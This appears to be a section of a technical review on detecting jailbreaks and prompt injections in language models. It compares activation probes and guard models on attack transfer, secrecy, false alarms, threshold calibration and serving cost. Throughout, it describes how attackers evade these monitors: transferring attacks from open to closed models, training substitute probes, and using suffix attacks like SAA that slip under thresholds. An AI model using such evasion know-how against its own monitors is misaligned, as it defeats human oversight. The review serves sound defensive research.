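Another model's activations are a poor substitute for the target model's when designing an attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function, where the second network's activations are a randomly rotated version of the first's. They calculate the most damaging small change to the first network's activations and apply it to the second's. With 4,096 activations, their formula puts the average size of the effect at about 1.2% of the effect on the first network, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. They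 also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that changes designed for one classifier's activations rarely fooled another.

A chatbot's users send it text, not activations. Gupta and colleagues describe two networks that give the same answer to every input, so an altered input that fools one also fools the other. Attackers may therefore be able to develop an attack on a model they can run, then use it against one they cannot inspect.

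### When attacks transfer between models

Early jailbreaks often transferred from open models to closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that prompts GCG produced for two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those closed models date from 2023 or earlier, and transfer is less predictable on models with heavier safety training.

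Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one model will transfer to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models were similar. They measured similarity by whether both models placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activation spaces. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and increased transfer. A closed model is therefore less protected if a similar open-weight model exists.

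*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that attacks hidden in images transfer little or not at all across more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts on the language part of such a model much as a direct change to its activations would. Their text attacks on pairs of these models succeeded on 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%.

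A jailbreak transferred to a closed model may draw an answer but still set off the model's probe. The provider of an open-weight model can keep less secret, because an attacker can compute the activations and train a similar probe. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, with every detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe missed 75% of the harmful answers obtained by attackers who were unaware of it, and 93% of those obtained by attackers who had trained their own probe. The researchers argue that any retrained probe finds the same direction in activation space, so hiding the original probe's weights gives little protection.

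Hiding activations from attackers has not solved the problem either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes on its closed Gemini models, but reports that the techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Private and public guard models

If an external detector has been published, an attacker can download a copy and score any number of drafts without the provider seeing them. A text that passes the copy will also pass the original at the same threshold. If the detector is private, the attacker has to learn from how the service reacts or practise on a different detector.

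Aremu and colleagues used a different guard, with 4 billion parameters, as a stand-in for two guards with 8 billion. The attacks got past Llama Guard 3 in 85% of cases and the larger Qwen3Guard in 79%. Attacks of the same type designed without considering a guard got past them in 90% and 88% of cases, so the stand-in gave no measurable advantage. The experiment shows that both guards were weak at this threshold, but it does not measure how much an exact copy would help an attacker.

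| Detector | What an attacker can reproduce | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a closed model | Similar attacks on a substitute model | The activations, the probe and the threshold |
| Probe on an open-weight model | The activations and a similar probe | The probe's exact weights and the threshold |
| Private guard model | The text the guard reads | The guard's weights and the threshold |
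| Public guard model | The guard's score for any text | The threshold, and whether the service uses this guard |

Attackers can inspect the least when the detector is a probe on a closed model, but secrecy protects a private guard in a similar way. Whether a detector is secret or public may matter more than whether it is internal or external to the model.

### What makes a good secret

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. In encryption, for example, the method is public and only the key is secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system.

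Retraining a detector and hiding its decisions from attackers are both difficult in practice. A probe takes little compute to retrain, but the new probe may be almost the same as the old one. A large guard model takes a lot of compute to retrain. If a service visibly refuses every prompt it flags, users can learn something about the detector's threshold from each refusal. An operator can avoid this by recording alarms silently, but then the model answers the attacker's prompt.

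Aremu and colleagues tried to give a white-box detector a secret key. Their method, activation watermarking, uses the key to choose a random direction in activation space. The operator then fine-tunes the protected model so that its activations point along that direction when it writes a harmful answer and the opposite way when it writes a harmless one. The detector measures the activations' average cosine similarity to the secret direction. Because the operator adds this signal through fine-tuning, an attacker cannot find it by studying the original model.

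Attackers who knew everything except the key could build the same detector with a key of their own. Attacks that evaded their version also evaded the real detector in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 24% to 59% across pairs of keys. But attacks of the same type by attackers unaware of the detector evaded it in 68% of cases, and an informed attacker could use those too. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that adaptive attacks outperform all others, because an adaptive attack that does worse is probably not the strongest one available. The 68% is therefore the safer estimate of what the detector misses, though it is still better than the 93% for the ordinary probe.

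Fine-tuning the model to use the key lowered its score on a coding benchmark by 2.2 percentage points, and replacing a leaked key requires fine-tuning again. The tests also assumed that attackers never see whether the detector has flagged their inputs.

Another argument for reading internals does not depend on keeping the detector secret. A model must represent harmful content somewhere to write it, so an attack that hides the content from one internal detector may expose it to another. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) combined several detectors, flagging an input if any of them did, and in one set of tests they never all failed at once. This is promising, but it covers only the attacks in those tests. Flagging an input when any detector does can also raise the false alarm rate. Five detectors that each flag 1% of benign inputs could together flag up to 5%.

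### Detection and classification are almost equally hard

Keeping a detector secret can make it harder to find an input that gets past it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers how hard it is to build an image detector for which no such input exists.

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either assigns an image to a category or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects a picture and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. Given an image z, the new classifier works as follows:

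1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, return its category.
2. If the system rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's category.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of x and lies within ε/2 of it. The search always finds something, because x is itself within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. Let w be the image whose category the classifier returns. It is also within ε/2 of z, so

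d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two images. The system accepted w, and it classifies correctly everything it accepts within ε of x. The category is therefore right.

With ε = 8/255, the system must handle changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, and the new classifier can handle changes of up to 4. If the attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 steps of the original.

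The search is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing each by at most 4 steps gives up to nine options per value. The search would have to check up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images.

Even so, the proof is a useful test of published claims. If a detector is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the proof implies a slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, while the best classifier of the time reached about 79%. Tramèr argues that slowness doesn't explain this gap, because robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. Existing methods reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but do much worse on new ones, and turning the detector into a classifier requires no extra data.

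Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr added up the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier well beyond the best one known. Four of them have appeared in earlier sections:

| Detector | Images | ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
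|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' extra category | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr thinks the dozen teams' detectors were probably less robust than their results suggested. Otherwise, the teams would have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing. Other researchers later broke several of the 14 detectors. Most of the teams had tested a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance. The proof casts doubt only on whether the detectors would catch every altered image within ε. They may well have caught the attacks in their own tests.

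Detectors with a mathematical guarantee fit the theory closely. One guaranteed 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier guaranteed 39% at 4/255.

The proof uses only the system's decisions to accept or reject and the categories it returns, so the result applies to detectors that read the model's internal activations as well as those that read only probabilities or pixels. The proof concerns whether a successful attack exists, not whether anyone can find it, so it doesn't address whether keeping the detector secret helps.

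### Why the proof applies less directly to jailbreaks

Tramèr's argument works with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Researchers could choose such a distance for text, such as the number of words that differ, but jailbreak attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers limit the change because turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack. A chatbot, however, should never give certain answers, no matter how far the prompt is from any earlier one.

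A small change to text can change the correct decision, as when "committing arson" becomes "investigating arson." A slow classifier that searches for a nearby prompt that the detector accepts could find the harmless request and wrongly treat the harmful one as safe.

The difficulty of finding an attack also matters more for text. An image attacker can follow gradients to a better attack, but text can only be changed in discrete steps. Rando and colleagues describe automatic search over text as close to random and say the strongest jailbreaks often come from human experts. That may be changing, since Kramár and colleagues report early success in automating adaptive tests of their probes. A detector still has practical value if a successful prompt exists but is too hard to find.

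A separate theorem applies directly to language models and does depend on what a detector can access. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a long computation to solve, too long for the filter but not for the model.

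They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, which supports the concern that a small guard may miss inputs that a larger model can interpret. But the theorem requires only that one such model exist, and they acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also do not prove that a detector with access to the model's internals would succeed.

### What a fair evaluation has to state

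Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A detector's threat model should separately specify what the attacker knows about the protected model and about the detector, and whether the attacker can see which inputs the detector flags.

Some researchers see no justification for testing only attackers who are unaware of the defence. Others disagree. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) study detectors of inputs unlike the training data, and do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for these detectors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) and Tehabsim and colleagues test jailbreak defences only with publicly known prompts, to see whether problems appear even without adaptive attackers. Such a test is enough to show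 that a detector fails, but if the detector passes, the result applies only to unaware attackers.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Tramèr discusses a detector by Raghuram and colleagues that missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits. The attacks were allowed to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, which is enough to replace a 3 with an 8. Against a competent attack, the detector should therefore have done no better than chance.

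An evaluation should also state how much effort the attacker made, including the number of attempts, because a success rate is hard to interpret without it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500.

Researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives each attack the same number of calls to the target model, partly because outsiders usually cannot tell how much computation a closed model uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports risk as a function of the attacker's computation, to separate attacks that are merely possible from those that are feasible. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a harmful field. In the simplest case,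 if an attempt costs $0.50 and one in 200 succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $100.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends on what the service does after an alarm. Aremu and colleagues count an attacker as beaten the first time the detector flags a harmful answer. This fits a service that closes the account at once and can stop the same person from opening another. If the service only refuses the prompt, the attacker can try again, and the same miss rate gives much less protection.

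## False alarms on real traffic

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 100 of them attacks, and screens them with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 41.6% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches about 42 attacks but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so only about one in 240 flagged prompts is an attack.

The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic, then

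precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

In this example π is 0.0001 and the precision is 0.4%. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, 100 of every 101 alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help more, making one alarm in 25 correct at the original detection rate. For half the alarms to be correct at that detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 24,000.

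Computer security researchers studied the problem of false alarms long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that flagged all 20 would still need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

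The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, and 100 in a million is only an assumption. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled 1.75% of 10,166 prompts from a public demo of Vicuna as jailbreaks. At that rate, 43% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But those prompts come from two weeks of an anonymous demo in spring 2023, so the rate on a commercial service today may be very different.

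Researchers usually test detectors on data with a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attacks in the record of an AI agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

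The formula doesn't depend on what the detector reads, so it applies equally to detectors outside the model. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a text classifier to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. Its F1 on ordinary test data was above 0.98. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 89% when one input in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

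### Calibration data and reference data

The 41.6% detection rate in the opening example was the highest any internal detector achieved with false positives capped at 1% in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. They compared four detectors that use the model's internals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) with a perplexity filter that scores text in short stretches. The protected models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and the attacks came from twelve families of published jailbreaks.

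A detector's scores depend on its reference data, such as MTK's anchor prompts, GradSafe's safe and unsafe examples, or the probe's training set, while its threshold depends on the calibration data. Tehabsim and colleagues vary the reference data and the calibration data separately.

New calibration data move only the threshold, but new reference data can change the scores, so an attack that used to score above most benign prompts may no longer do so. The operator then has to reset the threshold too. An evaluation that uses one reference set and one calibration set cannot show how much its results depend on either.

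### Thresholds that do not transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues first set every detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat. The table gives the share of those real users' prompts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
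|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK catches 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false-positive rate, with a threshold set on 200 benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues got a similar result on Llama-2, where MTK caught 92.9% of GCG attacks and flagged about 5% of unseen Dolly prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged almost a quarter of ToxicChat prompts.

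Chance explains only some of the excess. A threshold based on 200 prompts could produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9% by chance, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. The size of the calibration set is not the cause, since calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than calibrating it on Dolly.

The thresholds also failed on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The false alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

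MTK and the probe fail partly because their reference data include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore score as especially normal, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference data and its false-positive rate still at least doubled on every model.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the apparent success with the Dolly thresholds had come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

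### High AUROC, low detection

With the new thresholds, MTK missed almost all prompts from some attack families, even though its scores separated them well from benign prompts. SAA, which adds an optimised suffix to a request, is an extreme case. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA prompts but flagged only 11.4% of them.

A detector set to a 5% false-positive rate flags an attack only if the attack scores higher than about 95% of benign prompts. An attack that scores higher than 94% of them gets through, even though it raises the AUROC.

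Take 1,000 benign prompts and two families of 100 attacks each. Every attack in family A scores above 940 of the benign prompts and below the other 60. In family B, 94 attacks score above all the benign prompts and six score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.94 for both, but the detection rates are very different:

| Family | AUROC | Caught with 50 false alarms | Caught with 60 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
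| A | 0.94 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0.94 | 94% | 94% |

The results for SAA on Llama-2 resembled those for family A. Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more benign prompts out of 500. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore have changed whether the detector missed or caught nearly all the attacks. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate.

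The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a larger set with 850 different requests. MTK's detection rates on this set were just as low for Llama-2 (11.2%), Llama-3 (0.7%) and Vicuna (1.8%). On Mistral, MTK caught 99.9% of these prompts but only 10.8% of AutoDAN attacks and 12.4% of DrAttack attacks, although its AUROC was above 0.92 for both.

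The other internal detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Zulu translations, like SAA, were a common weak spot.

### Detection at a 1% budget

With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, again on real users' prompts, every detector caught fewer attacks. The table shows the average detection rate over the twelve families, with the average AUROC in brackets:

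| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% (0.935) | 17.4% (0.962) | 16.0% (0.943) | 36.9% (0.912) |
| Linear probe | 36.3% (0.950) | 41.6% (0.938) | 28.6% (0.881) | 18.8% (0.889) |
| GradSafe | 22.0% (0.937) | 20.0% (0.947) | 17.8% (0.786) | 21.3% (0.806) |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% (0.893) | 1.2% (0.591) | 0.8% (0.626) | 26.8% (0.930) |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% (0.574) | 16.0% (0.595) | 12.3% (0.588) | 8.5% (0.521) |

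AUROC was a poor guide to choosing among these detectors. On Llama-3, MTK had the highest AUROC in the table but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter's AUROC was only a little better than chance, yet it caught more attacks than MTK.

SAA accounts for much of the perplexity filter's score. With a 1% false-alarm budget, the filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while no internal detector caught more than 0.2% of them. On Vicuna, the filter caught 25.2% and the best internal detector caught 9.8%. Most of the other attack families use fluent text, and the filter caught an average of 4% to 10% across those eleven, depending on the model.

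These averages weight every attack family equally, but attackers can concentrate on whichever one works. The probe on Llama-3 caught none of the SAA prompts. If all 100 attacks in the opening example had been SAA, the perplexity filter would have caught all of them and the probe none, with about 10,000 false alarms each.

The opening example may overstate the probe's false alarm rate. The probe's threshold on Llama-3 was meant to allow 1% false alarms, but it flagged only 2 of the 500 test prompts, or 0.4%. At that rate, about one alarm in 97 would be correct. However, two flagged prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the result is compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

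### Changing the reference prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues first tested how much MTK depends on its anchors by drawing new anchor sets at random while keeping the test prompts and other random choices fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws. But the differences between sets were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts, so random draws alone could not show how much the anchors matter.

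Of the malicious anchors, 600 come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The researchers then replaced 200 of these with prompts in the form of SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 with other ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. After each change, they refitted MTK's outlier detector and reset the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate.

Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families. The figures are averages over three sets of anchors:

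| Anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-shaped replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new anchors raised detection of SAA from almost zero to 100% and lowered average detection of the other families by about six percentage points. The ordinary replacements did not improve SAA detection in this way, so the improvement came from the form of the new anchors. On Mistral, the new anchors lowered detection of SAA and reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

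On the other three models, SAA-shaped anchors presumably helped by giving new SAA prompts the malicious neighbours they had lacked. MTK's ranks showed that, without these anchors, SAA prompts had fewer malicious anchors nearby than benign prompts did, the reverse of what MTK's design assumes. The outlier detector can flag such prompts too, but at the 5% threshold it rarely did.

Accidental details of the reference data can affect a detector's measured performance. Three of the malicious anchors used for Llama-2 contained formatting errors, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random configurations, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these errors among the anchors. Replacing the faulty anchors with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC.

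The random seeds supplied with MTK, which determine the anchors among other things, also performed unusually well. Against about 50 alternatives, they ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Zhang and colleagues chose the seeds, but an operator who draws new anchors should expect somewhat worse results.

### Consequences for each kind of detector

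These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems. The attackers also did not know about the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe's code, which was written for Llama-2, to the other models. They also used an adapted version of HiddenDetect and warn against reading their results as a ranking. Some of the missed prompts may have done little damage, since only 3 of 40 answers that an automatic judge had rated harmful met a stricter standard in a manual check.

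The only external detector in the comparison was a perplexity filter, so the results do not show whether a guard model would have done better than the internal detectors. They do show that detectors that read activations or gradients can still perform poorly when the threshold is badly chosen. The size of the threshold error can also depend on the protected model, as it did for GradSafe on Llama-2 and Mistral.

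Detectors built from clean data could benefit most from realistic prompts, which can improve both their model of normal inputs and their threshold. But real traffic contains attacks. If 1.75% of the calibration prompts were jailbreaks and the operator set the threshold to flag 1% of all calibration prompts, even a detector that ranked every attack above every benign prompt would miss 43% of the attacks. If only 100 in a million prompts were attacks, this contamination would have little effect.

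Supervised detectors can learn from harmless prompts that resemble attacks, as HaloGuard does, but the benefit may be narrow. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 48% of a curated set of harmless lookalikes and 31% of harmless prompts about security-related subjects from public collections. Adding 419 curated lookalikes to the training data cut the false-positive rate on the curated set to 0.1% but left the rate on the public prompts at 31%. Testing only on the curated set would have missed these remaining false positives. Both sets were deliberately difficult, so neither result estimates the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

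The detection rate of ready-made external detectors also depends on the type of attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three public prompt-injection detectors, including two versions of Prompt Guard 2, for a 1% false-positive rate on one collection of benign prompts. With those thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Calibrating on benign prompts limits false alarms on similar prompts but does not guarantee any particular detection rate.

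The benign test prompts should also cover the ways people use the service. ToxicChat contains only the first message of each conversation, and more than 99% of it is in English. For Google's Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues included harmless prompts built from users' coding sessions, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They checked for false alarms only on non-coding prompts during development and only on coding prompts in the final test, to test the probes on unfamiliar material.

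Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. In the opening example, an operator who wants half the alarms to be right needs a rate of about one in 24,000, and a test on 500 prompts cannot distinguish that from one in 1,000. Even if the detector raised no false alarms during testing, the operator would need about 72,000 representative benign prompts to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

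## Who can run each kind of detector, and at what cost

A developer can attach a probe to its own chatbot, but a company that rents the same chatbot through an online service cannot, because it never receives the activations. An operator's access to the model therefore rules out many detectors before accuracy matters. The table compares four kinds of deployer:

| Deployer | What it can read | Detectors it can run |
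|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Everything, including gradients | All |
| Company hosting downloadable weights | Everything in principle, but its serving software may not expose it | All, with extra engineering for internal ones |
| Application built on a closed API | Text and sometimes token probabilities | Guard models, perplexity filters, comparisons of outputs, detectors that read a substitute model |
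| Vendor selling filters for many models | The text that customers send | Guard models and other text filters |

Anthropic and Google run probes on their own models. Developers who build on those models may benefit from the provider's probe, but they cannot see its scores, change its threshold or add categories. They can still use one guard model to screen inputs and another to screen outputs.

The vendor could also train probes for popular open-weight models. Each customer would then have to install the probe in its own serving software, and customers who use closed models could not install one.

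### What serving software exposes

Companies that host downloadable models usually run them on an inference engine, software that processes many users' requests efficiently. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, has been able to save activations since version 0.18.0. vLLM's developers added the feature to help train draft models, which are small models that speed up a larger model by predicting its next tokens (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*).

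Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 megabytes of activations for an 8,000-token prompt, whose English text takes up only about 30 kilobytes. The vLLM server therefore writes the activations to a file and returns the file's location. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the operator must also turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. These restrictions make the extraction feature better suited to collecting training data for a probe than to screening live traffic.

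Two add-ons are closer to what a detector needs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, an IBM plug-in that reads selected activations or attention values while vLLM serves the model. One example is a probe that reads the last token of an agent's prompt and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output.

The operator has to list the parts of the model that the detector reads, and the list is specific to the model and task. One example configuration lists 41 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in an IBM Granite model.

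The other add-on comes with probes already trained. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, presents probes for 29 open-weight models, including members of the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It also presents modified versions of the engines vLLM and SGLang. A company hosting one of the 29 models can use a probe without collecting labelled data.

None of these tools provides gradients, so a host using GradSafe would have to run the model in other software, probably as a second copy.

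### The cost of a probe and of a small guard

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe saves. A linear probe that reads every layer needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. With L layers of d activations each, the cost per token is

2Ld.

A language model uses each of its N parameters about once per token, also for a multiplication and an addition, so its cost per token is roughly 2N. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with a guard the size of Gemma 3 4B. They give the larger model 46 layers of 4,096 activations:

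2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations for the probe,
2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations for the guard.

The guard needs about 21,000 times as many operations.

However, the dimensions they use for Gemma 3 27B are wrong. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not list the number of layers or their width, but it gives 1,416 million parameters for the table that turns tokens into activations. With about 262,000 tokens, that implies a width of about 5,400. The model's Hugging Face configuration specifies 62 layers of 5,376 activations, and *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the same dimensions.

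The 46-layer figure may come from the previous generation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists Gemma 2 27B with 46 layers, but with a width of 4,608.

| Dimensions of the protected model | Probe operations per token | Guard's cost relative to the probe's |
|---|---|---|
| 46 layers of 4,096, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 377,000 | 21,000 times |
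| 62 layers of 5,376, as in the configuration | 667,000 | 12,000 times |

The guard's figure is about right because Gemma 3 4B has 3.9 billion parameters without its image component. The correction nearly halves the ratio, but the probe's arithmetic is still negligible.

A probe needs less computation than the guard only if the protected model is running anyway. Gemma 3 27B performs about 54 billion operations per token. When it is already answering the user, a probe adds about 0.001% to that and the guard adds about 15%. If an application uses a closed model and runs Gemma 3 27B only to read its activations, it has to perform all 54 billion extra operations per token, nearly seven times as many as the guard needs.

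### Measured delays and memory

Running a probe takes time both to retrieve the model's activations and to do the arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured both steps together on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Reading the last prompt token's activations at every layer and applying a linear probe took between 0.35 and 0.69 milliseconds, while processing a prompt typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. The probe predicted whether the model needed a tool, but a linear probe for detecting attacks would do the same amount of work.

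Ant Group tested SingProbe under heavier use, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests. The probe increased the time between output tokens by less than 0.5%. When it also processed the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 0.9% to 2.3% on average, though at some loads the measurements varied by more than that.

Copying activations out of the model can take much more time and storage. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations slowed generation substantially and filled about 3 terabytes. *HIVE* (2026) measured a 9.8% delay from capturing activations in a diffusion language model, which revises a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. A detector can avoid most of this overhead by computing its score where the activations already are and keeping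 only the score.

A guard model also needs its own memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with a built-in probe needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes. The same chatbot with a separate guard needed 8.0 gigabytes (with a small classifier) to 22.8 gigabytes (with Llama Guard 3). The relative difference would be smaller for a larger chatbot.

### When each detector can decide

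An external filter that reads only the prompt can run before the protected model or alongside it. Suppose the filter takes 50 milliseconds and the model takes 200 to produce its first word. If the filter runs first, users wait 250 milliseconds, but the model never processes blocked prompts. If the two run in parallel, the wait stays at 200 milliseconds, but the model also processes prompts that the filter blocks. If the filter took longer than 200 milliseconds, the operator would have to hold back the answer until the filter finished.

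An internal detector can't finish its check until the model has computed the layers it reads. A probe on layer 20 of a 32-layer model could in principle stop a prompt after about five-eighths of the processing, while MTK, which reads every layer, needs the full pass. Either can still block the prompt before the model generates any output, but only after the operator has used compute to process some or all of it.

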